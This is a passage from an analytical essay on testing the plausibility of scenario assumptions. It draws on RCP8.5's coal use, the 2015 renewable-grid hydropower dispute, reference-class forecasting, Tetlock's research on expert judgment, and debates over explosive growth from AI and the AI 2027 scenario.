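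Underground coal gasification has a poor record. Inventors proposed it in 1868, and most of the few dozen trials since then have run for only days or weeks. Soviet plants recovered less than 60 per cent of the coal's heating value, a Spanish trial in 1997 ended in an explosion, and several sites polluted the groundwater for years. Nobody has demonstrated the technology for long periods in deep seams. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi conclude that a modeller who counts on it might as well count on nuclear fusion. This record is a strong reason to think gasification is unlikely to rescue the scenario, but, as in the desalination example, it does not show that this is impossible.

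A scenario could also get around the limit on coal by burning other fuels. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi sketched a version of RCP8.5 that keeps the same energy demand but stays within coal reserves, which leaves a gap of 27,000 EJ. The century's total emissions depend on which energy sources fill that gap.

| What replaces the missing coal | Emissions, 2000–2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original RCP8.5) | 7,200 |
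| Natural gas | 6,100 |
| Renewables | 4,950 |
| Greater efficiency | 4,600 |

With gas in place of coal, emissions fall by only 15 per cent, although Ritchie and Dowlatabadi note that gas is the more efficient fuel, so the true figure would be lower than 6,100. Someone defending a scenario with very high emissions could therefore assume much less coal, but would have to show where the extra gas would come from. RCP8.5 already uses 17,000 EJ of gas from unconventional sources such as shale, along with 21,000 EJ of unconventional oil, and Ritchie and Dowlatabadi doubt that the world could produce much more of either. So assuming gas instead of coal raises the same question about reserves and resources.

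Pielke's claim that RCP8.5 is "not plausible by any standard" because of its coal use is stronger than this evidence supports. He also writes that the model behind it applied no geological constraint, but Ritchie and Dowlatabadi reproduce the coal supply curve that the model's developers reported for it. That curve may be far too generous, but this would make the constraint too loose rather than absent. The coal argument supports calling RCP8.5's coal use very improbable, which is enough to call it implausible unless the agreed probability threshold is extremely low.

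### Cheap coal and static solar

A scenario can stay within every physical limit and still contradict itself. A contradiction shows that its assumptions can't all be true, but not which one to drop. The critic should therefore make the smallest change that removes the contradiction and check whether the scenario's conclusion still follows.

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi point to a mismatch in RCP8.5. The cost of investing in coal keeps falling, while the learning curves for solar, wind and nuclear power, which describe how costs fall as production grows, stay flat. One technology can improve while others stagnate, so this isn't strictly a contradiction, but the scenario needs a reason for the difference. In RCP8.5's storyline, the reason is that slow economic growth holds back progress in energy technology, but slow growth should hold back coal technology too.

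Economies sometimes lock themselves into a technology because building more of it makes it cheaper, which leads people to build still more. A defender of the scenario could argue that this would happen with coal, while solar power would improve little because few panels were built. However, something has to start the process, and solar power was already getting cheaper when the scenario came out. The mismatch in learning rates weakens the case for a coal-dominated future but doesn't refute it. Rerunning the model with the same learning rate for every technology would show how much of the projected coal use depends on that mismatch.

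Van Vuuren and colleagues give a reason why renewables might stop getting cheaper in their High scenario. The materials for solar panels, wind turbines and batteries could become scarce in some regions and hard to trade. This fits the storyline they chose, in which rival countries put up trade barriers. But Ritchie and Dowlatabadi note that a coal-dominated world would rely heavily on international trade in hard coal, so the same barriers should make coal more expensive for countries that import it. China, India and the United States could still burn their own coal. To be consistent, a modeller has to apply the barriers to coal as well as to the materials for renewables.

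Some models are inconsistent in a stricter sense because they use Rogner's figures directly. His method credits each deposit with all future productivity gains at once, so miners in these models can work in 2020 at costs that depend on the technology of 2070. This is a logical error, but it may not matter much to RCP8.5. About two-thirds of the scenario's coal emissions come after 2050, when much of the assumed progress would already have happened, if it happens at all. Other models avoid the error by recalculating costs in each period.

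### An error or an assumption

When two numbers in a study conflict, the writers may have made a mistake, or they may have assumed something that readers missed. In 2015 Mark Jacobson of Stanford University and three colleagues published a simulation of the United States running entirely on wind, water and solar power in the 2050s. They reported that supply could always meet demand at low cost. In *Evaluation of a proposal for reliable low-cost grid power*, Clack, Qvist and colleagues (2017) accused them of modelling errors and implausible assumptions.

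Clack and colleagues' clearest example was hydropower. They took the study's supporting tables to imply that American dams could produce at most about 145 gigawatts (GW) at any moment, around 50 per cent more than existing dams can. But one of the study's graphs showed hydropower output above 1,300 GW, about nine times that maximum. They called this a modelling mistake.

Jacobson and his colleagues replied in the same journal that the high output was intentional. They had assumed that engineers would add turbines to existing dams, so that the dams could release water much faster for short periods without producing more energy over the year. They cited a footnote to their tables and a message they had sent to Clack in February 2016. They acknowledged leaving out the cost of the extra turbines, which they estimated at about 3 per cent of the whole system's cost.

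The yearly total limits energy, but the dispute is about power, so the total doesn't settle it. American dams generate roughly 250 terawatt-hours a year. At 1,300 GW they would generate that much in about eight days, so short bursts at that level would fit within the annual limit.

Documents from before the study's publication would help to show whether the assumption was intended or a mistake. If the input files contain a deliberately raised limit on output, or an early draft mentions new turbines, the assumption was intended. If the code has no limit on hourly output, a mistake is more likely. A footnote that fixes only the yearly total is consistent with both explanations, and a message sent after publication is weak evidence of what the modellers originally intended. The missing cost somewhat supports the critics, since someone who planned to install more than 1,000 GW of turbines would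 probably have priced them, although people do forget costs they meant to include.

If the assumption was intended, it still has to be physically possible. The dams would need room for the turbines and much wider pipes to feed them, and the rivers below would have to carry more than ten times the present maximum flow from the turbines without flooding the towns on their banks. Evidence on this would come from engineers' surveys of individual dams, not from the critics' employment history, which Jacobson raised in EcoWatch's *4 Reasons Nuclear and Fossil Fuel Supporters Criticizing 100% Renewable Energy Plan*.

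The broader claim, that a fully renewable grid can be reliable and cheap, may hold without the added turbines. Capping hydropower and running the simulation again would test this. In 2018 Jacobson and other colleagues published new simulations for 20 regions of the world, including some with no turbines added to dams, and reported that supply still met demand at low cost. If those results are sound, the broader claim doesn't depend on the hydropower assumption. But they don't correct the 2015 study or show whether its 1,300 GW figure was a mistake.

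### A model that returns its inputs

Modellers often defend a scenario's consistency by pointing out that a computer model produced it. The strength of this defence depends on what the model does. *Technical analysis of IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin and Wynne, 1984) examined a famous set of global energy scenarios that the institute IIASA had spent seven years producing with linked computer models. One of these was an early version of MESSAGE, which IIASA later used to build RCP8.5. MESSAGE finds the cheapest mix of energy sources that meets a given demand.

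Keepin and Wynne found that the results largely restated what the analysts had assumed about how much energy the world would need, what each source would cost and how fast each could grow. Small changes in the assumed costs could also produce a very different mix of sources. Keepin and Wynne concluded that the scenarios were closer to opinion than to scientific analysis. Wolf Häfele, who had led the IIASA programme, published a rebuttal with Rogner the same year.

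An invented example shows how a model can have both faults. Suppose nuclear power costs 2 cents a unit and coal 3 cents, and the analyst allows nuclear to supply at most 40 per cent of demand. The cheapest mix is 40 per cent nuclear and 60 per cent coal, which is obvious without a computer. The mix stays the same if nuclear costs 2.9 cents, but jumps to 100 per cent coal at 3.1 cents. The arithmetic is correct each time, but the output is no better supported than the analyst's cost estimates and 40 per cent limit.

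Showing that a model only returns its inputs weakens the model's support for its conclusion, but the inputs may still be right. A sensitivity analysis can show whether a particular result has this fault.

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi suspect that the return to coal in modern scenarios is a result of this kind. Assessed oil reserves cover only a few decades, while assessed coal reserves have covered a century or more. A model in which demand keeps growing will use up the known oil and fill the gap with coal. They looked for bends in the scenarios at the dates when this should happen and found them around 2030 and 2050. But they acknowledge in a note that the bends could also mark when modellers expect oil to become more expensive, which would be a sensible reason to switch. A more direct test would be to end the coal supply curve at 25,500 EJ, their highest estimate of recoverable coal, and run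 the models again.

The 223 baselines came from 22 models, and the models behind the main scenarios all took their coal supply curves from Rogner's method. Their agreement that coal will be plentiful is therefore weak evidence about how much coal the world can mine.

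## Compare the assumption with past rates of change

When an assumption breaks no physical limit, critics often object that nothing has ever grown, or shrunk, that fast. This is a rebutting objection, because past rates are evidence about future ones. It can be anything from very strong to almost worthless, depending on which past cases the critic picked, how she measured them, how many there are, and whether the causes behind them still operate.

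In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described two ways of making a forecast. A planner who takes the inside view studies the case at hand and plans how to overcome its obstacles. A planner who takes the outside view ignores those details and looks up how a group of similar cases, called the reference class, turned out. For example, a family that hopes to renovate its kitchen in six weeks takes the outside view by asking how long similar renovations took their neighbours. Kahneman and Lovallo thought the outside view was much more likely to produce a realistic forecast when people apply both views with equal skill.

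### Feasibility spaces

*The feasibility of climate action* (Jewell and Cherp, 2023) combines the two views in a "feasibility space", a chart of past cases on which an analyst also plots the assumption. The analyst first states exactly what has to happen, where and by when. She then collects past cases with similar causes, measures them adjusting for differences in size, and plots them along with anything that affected the outcome, such as the size of the electricity system. Finally, she adds the assumption to the chart and asks whether any feature of it would justify expecting a different result.

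Cherp and colleagues did this for wind and solar power in 2021, using 60 countries that account for about 95 per cent of the world's electricity. Growth in a country usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. They measured the fastest growth as the extra electricity generated in a year, divided by the country's total supply. Among countries where growth had stabilised, the median maximum for onshore wind was 0.8 per cent a year, with the middle half between 0.6 and 1.1 per cent. In half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, wind power grew faster than 1.3 per cent a year worldwide. In those scenarios, the world would have to exceed the maximum rates of at least three-quarters of these countries, even though the world rate is an average across countries that reach their fastest growth at different times.

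The result depends on which past cases are included. Vinichenko and colleagues studied how quickly countries had cut coal, oil and gas in power generation. They left out declines caused by war or economic collapse, since climate scenarios assume neither, and small electricity systems, where most of the recorded declines had happened. Both exclusions are reasonable, but they can remove some of the fastest declines, so it helps to show the result with and without the excluded cases.

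Defenders of an assumption often reply that the future will differ from the past because of stronger climate policies, cheaper renewables and poor countries that skip straight to clean technology. Jewell and Cherp answer that policies, falling costs and imitation also shaped the past, as did the vested interests and local opposition that held them back. A defender therefore has to name a cause that is new or stronger and show that it would change the overall outcome. Some of these claims can be tested. If countries that start late grow faster because they can buy mature equipment, their maximum growth rates should be higher, but Cherp and colleagues found that they were not.

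Matching a past rate is not enough to show that an assumption is realistic either. One official scenario for Australia's main electricity market has coal power falling about as fast as coal did in Britain from 2007 to 2017 and oil did in France from 1974 to 1984. But British electricity demand was shrinking, and France was replacing oil mainly with nuclear power. The Australian scenario includes neither shrinking demand nor nuclear power, so its defenders need another reason to expect the same speed.

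### A threshold for wind power

In 2021, Brutschin and colleagues set fixed thresholds for comparisons of this kind. They rated each decade of a scenario as a low, medium or high concern on each of 24 indicators. Wind power is a medium concern if its share of electricity rises by more than 10 percentage points in a decade, and a high concern if it rises by more than 20.

Suppose a scenario has wind growing from 8 to 26 per cent of electricity between 2030 and 2040. The rise is 18 points, so the concern is medium. If wind reached 30 per cent instead, the rise would be 22 points and the concern would be high. The lower threshold, for medium concern, averages one point a year over the ten years. That is close to the 1.1 per cent a year that only a quarter of countries had exceeded in their best period.

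The thresholds for nuclear power are half as high, at 5 and 10 points, because large plants tend to spread more slowly than small, mass-produced equipment. Yet nuclear power's share of French electricity rose by about 50 points in the 1980s, which shows that a change rated a "high concern" is far from impossible. The French case doesn't refute thresholds meant for the world as a whole, since one rich country with a determined government can move much faster than the average.

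Jewell and Cherp doubt that anyone can set such thresholds reliably, because that requires knowing the combined effect of everything that drives or blocks a change. For example, a limit on carbon prices based on economic damage leaves out public resistance to the tax. Brutschin and colleagues present their ratings as showing where concerns lie, and they published a tool that lets readers change the thresholds. A critic who uses the ratings should change the thresholds slightly and check whether her verdict still holds.

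### How fast, and for how long

The same growth can look ordinary or unprecedented depending on how an analyst measures it. A technology that goes from 1 to 2 GW has grown by 100 per cent, while one that goes from 100 to 150 GW has grown by 50 per cent but added 50 times as much capacity. Measuring growth in percentages makes small technologies look fast, while measuring it in absolute amounts does the same for recent technologies, because the world economy is larger than it used to be. Dividing the amount added by the size of the system, such as total electricity supply or GDP, reduces both problems.

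How long a technology takes to grow also matters. In 2013 Wilson and colleagues compared the growth of low-carbon power technologies in climate scenarios with the past growth of technologies such as oil refineries and coal power stations. They measured how much capacity each technology added, relative to the size of the energy system, and how many years this took. Historically, technologies that grew more also took longer. The scenarios showed a similar pattern but with less growth over the same length of time, so they looked conservative by comparison. This surprised Wilson and colleagues because some of the technologies grew fast in percentage terms, and they treated the result with caution because they had few data points.

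Kramer and Haigh had reached the opposite conclusion in 2009. They measured the growth of the world's major energy sources in absolute units, and Jewell and Cherp count the 2009 study among those that support the worry that climate scenarios assume change that is too fast. A critic who cites only one of these two studies is also choosing the measure that led to its conclusion.

Whether the coal assumption in RCP8.5 looks fast also depends on the period used for comparison. If coal use in 2100 is 6.5 times the 2019 level, it grows by an average of about 2.3 per cent a year for 81 years. World coal use grew faster than that between 2000 and 2013, at roughly 4 per cent a year, but it grew by only about 1.6 per cent a year over the whole twentieth century. The assumed rate is therefore fast only compared with growth over a similarly long period, and there is just one earlier century of comparable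 data. The evidence about coal supply and prices is a much stronger objection to the assumption.

### What "never" proves

Suppose that none of 20 past cases reached the rate a scenario assumes. To see how much this proves, let p be the true frequency of cases that do reach it. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of this result is the upper end of a 95 per cent bound:

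(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The table gives the exact values.

| Past cases, none reaching the rate | Upper bound on the frequency |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 600 | 0.5% |

Twenty clean cases are therefore compatible with a frequency as high as 14 per cent. The true frequency may be far lower, but 20 cases are too few to show that. A critic would need about 600 clean cases to bring this upper bound down to 0.5 per cent, the level at which the town could skip its sea wall.

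Past cases are rarely independent, which weakens the evidence further. Twenty countries may have bought turbines from the same manufacturers, copied one another's subsidies and gone through the same financial crisis. If the countries form four groups of five, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the twenty cases provide about as much information as seven independent ones. The bound then rises from 14 to about 36 per cent.

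A case also counts as a trial only if the outcome could have happened in it. The record of a country that never tried to close its coal plants quickly is weak evidence of how quickly a determined country could close them.

However, a bare count ignores how far the assumption lies from the record. If none of 20 men is taller than 2.5 metres, the rule still allows up to 14 per cent of men to be that tall. That limit is far too high, because heights cluster closely around the average and we know roughly how rare extreme heights are. Growth rates are less regular, but an assumption at ten times the record is still much less probable than one just above it. A critic who relies on the distance from the record should explain why she expects rates beyond it to become rare quickly.

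### Solar and nuclear power

Solar power is the best-known case of a cautious forecast proving too low. In 2009 the world had about 23 GW of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency projected 244 GW by 2030. *The Economist* reported in 2024 that the world passed that figure in 2016 and had 1,419 GW by 2023. The projection implied growth of about 12 per cent a year, but actual growth averaged about 34 per cent. Even Greenpeace's 2009 projection of 921 GW by 2030 was too low.

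The agency repeated the error in its later projections. For years its main scenarios showed annual installations staying roughly level, but actual installations rose each year. These scenarios depended on policy assumptions, so they weren't strictly forecasts, but many readers used them as forecasts.

Past growth was a reasonable guide here, because solar capacity had already grown by more than 30 per cent a year in the decade before 2009. Forecasters wrongly expected that growth to stop soon. Each doubling of total production had cut the price of panels by roughly a fifth, and cheaper panels attracted new buyers, so the cause of the growth was still present.

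Extrapolating nuclear power's growth in the same way would have produced a large overestimate. Nuclear capacity was also growing by more than 30 per cent a year in the early 1970s. In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency projected about 4,450 GW by 2000, but the world reached only about 350 GW. The slower growth of earlier fuels would have been a better guide. The energy researcher Vaclav Smil estimates that coal took about 35 years to go from 5 to 25 per cent of the world's energy, and that natural gas took about 55. Nuclear power supplied about 1 per cent in 1974. The projected reactors would have raised that share to about a third in 26 years, even if world energy use had kept growing at 5 per cent a year.

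Cost trends might have distinguished the two cases in advance, since solar panels were getting cheaper while American reactors were already getting more expensive, but this is easier to see in hindsight. Brutschin and colleagues assumed in their thresholds that small, mass-produced technologies spread faster than large ones. That belief rests partly on how solar and nuclear power turned out, so a fair test would have to use technologies whose outcome is still unknown.

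Solar power has also grown faster than the newer benchmarks. Cherp and colleagues estimated that solar's maximum growth rate in the median country was 0.6 per cent of electricity supply a year. According to the energy think tank Ember, world solar generation grew in 2024 by an amount equal to about 1.5 per cent of world electricity supply. The first figure is the peak of a fitted curve and the second is a single year's increase, so they are not the same measure, but the gap is large. Growth that seems to have levelled off can also speed up again. Annual solar installations in Germany fell after about 2012, then passed their old record in 2023.

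### Two classes, two verdicts

Two people can follow the procedure carefully and still disagree because they chose different reference classes. For example, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI that could do most or all human work would make the world economy grow by more than 30 per cent in a year, about ten times its usual rate.

Earlier technologies are an obvious reference class for AI. Electricity, cars, aircraft and computers changed how people live, but income per person in the United States kept growing at around 2 per cent a year. In their debate *The Great Inflection*, Clancy and Besiroglu say that many economists doubt AI would speed up growth dramatically.

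The other class is the long history of the economy itself. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that growth has become about 30 times faster since the first farming societies, an increase of 1.5 orders of magnitude (powers of ten). In that time, they count one bottleneck that stopped the acceleration, the slowing of population growth. They then estimate the chance that growth could become ten times faster, one more order of magnitude, without meeting another bottleneck:

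1 / (1 + 1/1.5) = 0.6

This leaves a 40 per cent chance that a new bottleneck gets in the way first, so a great acceleration is far from implausible judging by this reference class.

Neither class contains much evidence. Four technologies without an acceleration give an upper bound of 53 per cent by the calculation above, and the 40 per cent comes from a single bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu choose between the classes by looking at causes. Labour is the most important input to the economy, and investors can't produce more of it the way they can produce more machines. AI that replaced workers in general would remove that restriction, but a fusion reactor would not. This is a good reason to treat such AI differently from earlier technologies, but it applies only if AI can do nearly everything, since AI that did only some jobs would belong in the same class as computers.

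If it remains unclear which reference class is right, a critic can give weight to both. If one class implies a probability of 0.1 per cent for an assumption and the other implies 30 per cent, equal weights give about 15 per cent. To get a result below 0.5 per cent, the critic would have to give the second class a weight of less than about 1.3 per cent. A critic who calls an assumption implausible because of one reference class is therefore also claiming that the other class is almost certainly the wrong one to use.

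### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu don't treat the lack of a precedent as decisive. They list nine objections to explosive growth and estimate how likely each is to prevent it if AI can replace most human labour. On their scale, "unlikely" means a 10 to 33 per cent chance and "very unlikely" means 1 to 10 per cent.

| Objection | Main reason for the grade | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
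|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | England's bans on exporting machinery failed to stop the spread of industry | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital will run short | Land and energy use could grow at least a hundredfold | Unlikely |
| Automation will be slow | Automating the last tasks brings the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI will be too unreliable to use widely | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
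| Official statistics will miss the growth | Past GDP estimates show little consistent bias | Unlikely |
| Research will become too hard | More AI workers could raise output without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| People will prefer human work | Output could still rise about eightfold | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them replaced labour in general | Very unlikely |
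| Physical limits will stop growth | The limits are too far away | Very unlikely |

They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if such AI arrives. They also warn that the objections overlap, so readers can't simply multiply the grades.

Separate grades let a critic challenge one without rejecting the whole estimate. For example, the grade for shortages depends partly on a claim that a hundredfold expansion would allow explosive growth if it took 20 years or less. Spread evenly over 20 years, that expansion is about 26 per cent a year, which is just below the 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth. To exceed that threshold, the expansion would have to take less than about 17 and a half years, or be uneven enough for growth to exceed 30 per cent in one year.

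The same grade relies on China's growth, which was about 10 per cent a year for long periods and about 15 per cent in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu reason that 30 per cent is only double the best rate. But China was catching up with richer countries, partly by adopting technology they already had, and the world as a whole has no richer economy to catch up with. China is therefore a weak precedent for the world economy by the tests of size and cause, and this grade should probably be somewhat higher.

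The eightfold figure comes from a formula for an economy in which tasks depend on one another. If people must still do a fraction f of the tasks and AI makes the rest almost free, output rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. It is negative here, and a lower value means that tasks are harder to replace. With f = 0.25 and ρ = −2, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic, the factor is 8. An eightfold rise in eight years means growth of about 30 per cent a year, but in 40 years it means only about 5 per cent. The objection from human preferences is therefore much stronger if automation is also slow.

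Their usual range for ρ comes from studies of how American firms have substituted machines for workers. Those studies cover modest changes, and nobody has observed an economy in which one input became thousands of times more plentiful. If the remaining tasks became harder to replace as the amount of AI work grew, output would rise by less than the formula predicts.

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond replies that Erdil and Besiroglu's result depends on "knife-edge" assumptions about returns to scale. In their main model, growth keeps accelerating if r + d is greater than 1. The parameter d describes how output responds when all physical inputs grow together (at d = 1, doubling them doubles output), and r describes how effectively research effort raises productivity. With an estimate of 0.32 for r, any d above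 0.68 is enough, so the assumption isn't knife-edge. Hammond's better point is that r may fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, in which case d would have to exceed 1. The argument from the main model would then fail, but Erdil and Besiroglu have a second argument, based on the rapid growth of the AI workforce, that doesn't need new ideas.

Hammond also argues that people's limited time and appetite for consumption would hold growth back. He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine growth of 30 per cent a year "on a sustained basis". Erdil and Besiroglu's definition requires only one year at that rate, so a short burst would fit both views.

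Later work by economists has put more weight on bottlenecks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) describes a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti on how "weak links", the tasks that hold back all the others, limit the gains from automation. In their figures, output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion is perhaps detectable some time after 2100. This delays explosive growth without ruling it out, so it mainly supports the objection that automation will be slow. If Jones and Tonetti are right about the timing, that objection alone would be enough to overturn Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for this century, and "unlikely" is too low a grade for the objection.

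## Weigh expert opinion and rival forecasts

Many critics rely on experts who find an assumption implausible, or on a lower official projection, instead of comparing the assumption with past rates themselves. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the experts or the agency would have given a different answer if the assumption were true.

Suppose an engineer tells a ship's captain that the boiler won't last another voyage. The captain should take the warning seriously if the engineer has usually been right about boilers. A second engineer who agrees adds to the evidence if she has inspected the boiler herself, but adds hardly any if she agrees because she trusts her colleague. If both engineers condemn every boiler over 20 years old, and the captain already knows this boiler's age, their opinions give him no new evidence.

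### How often "impossible" events happened

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting and scoring experts' predictions about politics and economics, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Some 280 experts made about 28,000 predictions, according to *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011). Each question offered three outcomes, according to Collins's review of the book, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. The outcomes might be GDP growth below 1.75 per cent, above 3.25 per cent or in between. The experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10.

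*The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (Epstein, 2019) reports that events experts declared impossible or nearly impossible happened 15 per cent of the time, and that more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. A newspaper review of Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*, gives the same 15 per cent and puts the second figure at about 27 per cent. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events in which experts had 90 per cent confidence happened about 70 per cent of the time.

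Expert opinion has some value as evidence, although people often quote the 15 per cent as proof that it is worthless. If one of three outcomes always happens, an outcome picked at random has a one in three chance. The outcomes that experts all but ruled out happened less than half as often as that. The odds fall from 1:2 to 15:85, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.35. A verdict of "impossible" with that ratio would lower an assumption's probability from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent, still well above the 0.5 per cent at which the town could skip its sea wall.

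Even some of that reduction may reflect knowledge that didn't require an expert. Gardner and Tetlock report that simple rules predicting more of the same did slightly better than the average expert. If an expert was only extrapolating from past rates, a critic who has already counted those rates against an assumption shouldn't also give the expert's doubt full weight.

The 15 per cent failure rate for "impossible" also comes only from the kinds of questions Tetlock asked. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that these questions were hard and the available answers were all fairly sensible, so that, as Collins puts it, nobody could predict that GDP would grow by a million per cent. Experts asked to rule out absurdities would have a much better record. But people seldom argue about absurdities, and a disputed assumption in a serious scenario is probably more like Tetlock's questions.

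An expert who used whole points on the scale and thought an outcome had a 2 per cent chance had to give it either 0 or 10 per cent. The study can therefore show that experts were overconfident, but not whether they could tell a 2 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance. A critic who calls an assumption negligible often needs to make that distinction.

Defending scenarios, the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argued that it is hard to see how critics can be certain that a scenario departs from "a reality that is not yet known". Tetlock's results support this as a warning against certainty, but critics are still worth considering because the events that experts dismissed happened less often than other events.

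### Who says "impossible"

Gardner and Tetlock divide the experts into two overlapping groups, using Isaiah Berlin's terms. "Hedgehogs" applied one favourite idea to many subjects, while "foxes" drew on many sources and were less sure of themselves. The foxes had modest but real predictive ability, but the hedgehogs did worse than if they had given every outcome the same probability. Hedgehogs were also far more likely to call something certain or impossible. The strongest verdicts therefore came disproportionately from the weaker forecasters, and a critic looking for a quotable expert is likely to choose one of them.

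The two groups did not differ in qualifications or access to classified information. Tetlock writes in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of his book, that how experts think matters far more than what they think. A reader without a record of an expert's past forecasts can at least check whether the expert gives probabilities, mentions opposing evidence and says what would change their mind.

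Experts are also slow to change their minds. According to Collins, when a result surprised them, foxes moved their estimates by about 59 per cent of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19 per cent. An expert consensus may therefore lag behind the evidence, especially in a field that changes quickly, so it matters when a survey was conducted and when its participants last looked closely at the subject.

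Expert judgment can err in a scenario's favour too. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, Tetlock asked some of his experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the simple question added up to 1, as they should. He then split the outcomes into detailed stories about elections, referendums and economic downturns. The probabilities the experts gave these stories added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes. Each story seemed more likely once it had details. Anyone consulting experts about a scenario should therefore ask for the probability of the disputed assumption before showing them the story around it.

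### A record on similar questions

Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals, meaning that events to which they give a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. Gardner and Tetlock credit this to explicit predictions and quick, clear feedback. Energy modellers who predict coal use in 2100 will not get that feedback in their lifetimes, so nobody can have a track record on that question. The nearest substitute is a track record on shorter-term forecasts of coal use.

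There is some evidence that specialists' short-range record can substitute for a long-range one when judging their forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead, about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on the topics where specialists had no short-range advantage. If coal specialists can't beat outsiders at predicting coal use five years ahead, there is little reason to prefer their opinion about 2100.

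This was a small study, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure of expertise was crude and that forecasters had little time to think. The result also depended on a few events. If Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, the specialists' advantage would have been larger, but a nuclear war in that time would have erased it. Tetlock and colleagues add that specialists may have career reasons to exaggerate the importance of their subject, and expected nuclear specialists, for example, to overestimate the risk of nuclear weapons spreading. When such specialists call a danger implausible, their opinion counts for more because it goes against that interest.

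When experts estimate the chance of an event over a long period, it matters whether the question is about each year or the whole period. By the calculation behind the rule of three, an event with probability p in each of n independent cases has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of happening at least once. A 1 per cent chance each year therefore becomes 63.4 per cent over a century. People tend to underestimate how quickly such risks add up, and some simply repeat the yearly figure. If an expert gives a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a political change that would restart the growth of coal, the chance over 75 years is about 31 per cent. A critic who quotes the expert should say which period the figure covers.

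### When agreement adds evidence

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock discusses advisers who all put the probability of an event at 70 per cent. If they relied on different evidence, such as intercepted codes for one of them, the combined probability should be higher than 70 per cent. For example, if two advisers started at 50 per cent and each moved to 70 per cent on independent evidence, together they would justify about 84 per cent. If both had read the same report, the combined probability would still be 70 per cent.

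The difference is larger for improbable assumptions. Suppose several experts start by giving an assumption a 10 per cent chance, and each concludes from their own evidence that 2 per cent is right. Each piece of evidence then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.18. Two independent pieces lower the probability to 0.4 per cent, and three lower it to below 0.1 per cent. But if all the experts rely on one influential paper, the probability stays at 2 per cent however many there are. Real experts usually fall in between, because they share textbooks and colleagues but also know different things.

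A critic can learn more by asking three experts how they reached their opinion than by counting a hundred signatures on a statement. With a survey, it helps to check whether groups that use different methods, such as mining engineers and commodity traders, agree.

Averaging forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95 per cent of the individual hedgehogs, because their extreme errors offset one another. The average fox forecast beat only about 70 per cent of foxes, who had fewer extreme errors to cancel. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone shares, so a large panel can give a precise median that is far too low.

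### AI experts and a coding benchmark

The Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, surveys experts about AI and compares their forecasts with what happens. In 2026 it reported that recent results on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, suggested that the median expert was underestimating progress. On one coding benchmark, the median forecast for the top score in 2026 was 14 per cent, but a system had already scored 33 per cent on one set of the problems.

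The institute cautioned about later sets of problems. Adding new problems to a benchmark changes its difficulty, and the older ones may have been in a system's training data. The comparison is therefore only as reliable as the match between the problems the experts had in mind and those on which the system scored 33 per cent.

Results should exceed a good median forecast about half the time, so a single result above the median proves little. The size of the error is more informative here, since the score was more than double the forecast. Several large errors in the same direction would be stronger evidence of a shared bias, though forecasts about similar benchmarks tend to be wrong together, so they don't count as separate trials.

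The institute's finding weakens the objection that AI 2027's rate of progress is implausible because most experts expect slower progress. These experts seem to have underestimated the speed of progress on a related question. But the finding doesn't show that the scenario's dates are right, because experts could underestimate test scores and still be right that companies will take years to automate research, even with high-scoring AI systems. To judge that, a critic would need the experts' record of forecasting the use of AI in real work.

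### A company's own forecast

In April 2025 a critic called AI 2027's revenue figures implausible. The scenario gives its leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, revenue of $140 billion in 2027. The critic treated OpenBrain as OpenAI and objected that this was more than OpenAI was forecasting. Bloomberg had reported in March that OpenAI expected revenue of $12.7 billion in 2025, $29.4 billion in 2026 and over $125 billion in 2029.

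This was a reasonable objection at the time. A company knows its own customers and prices, and one raising money has an incentive to forecast high. If even OpenAI did not expect to reach $125 billion until 2029, a scenario that passed that figure two years earlier needed a good explanation.

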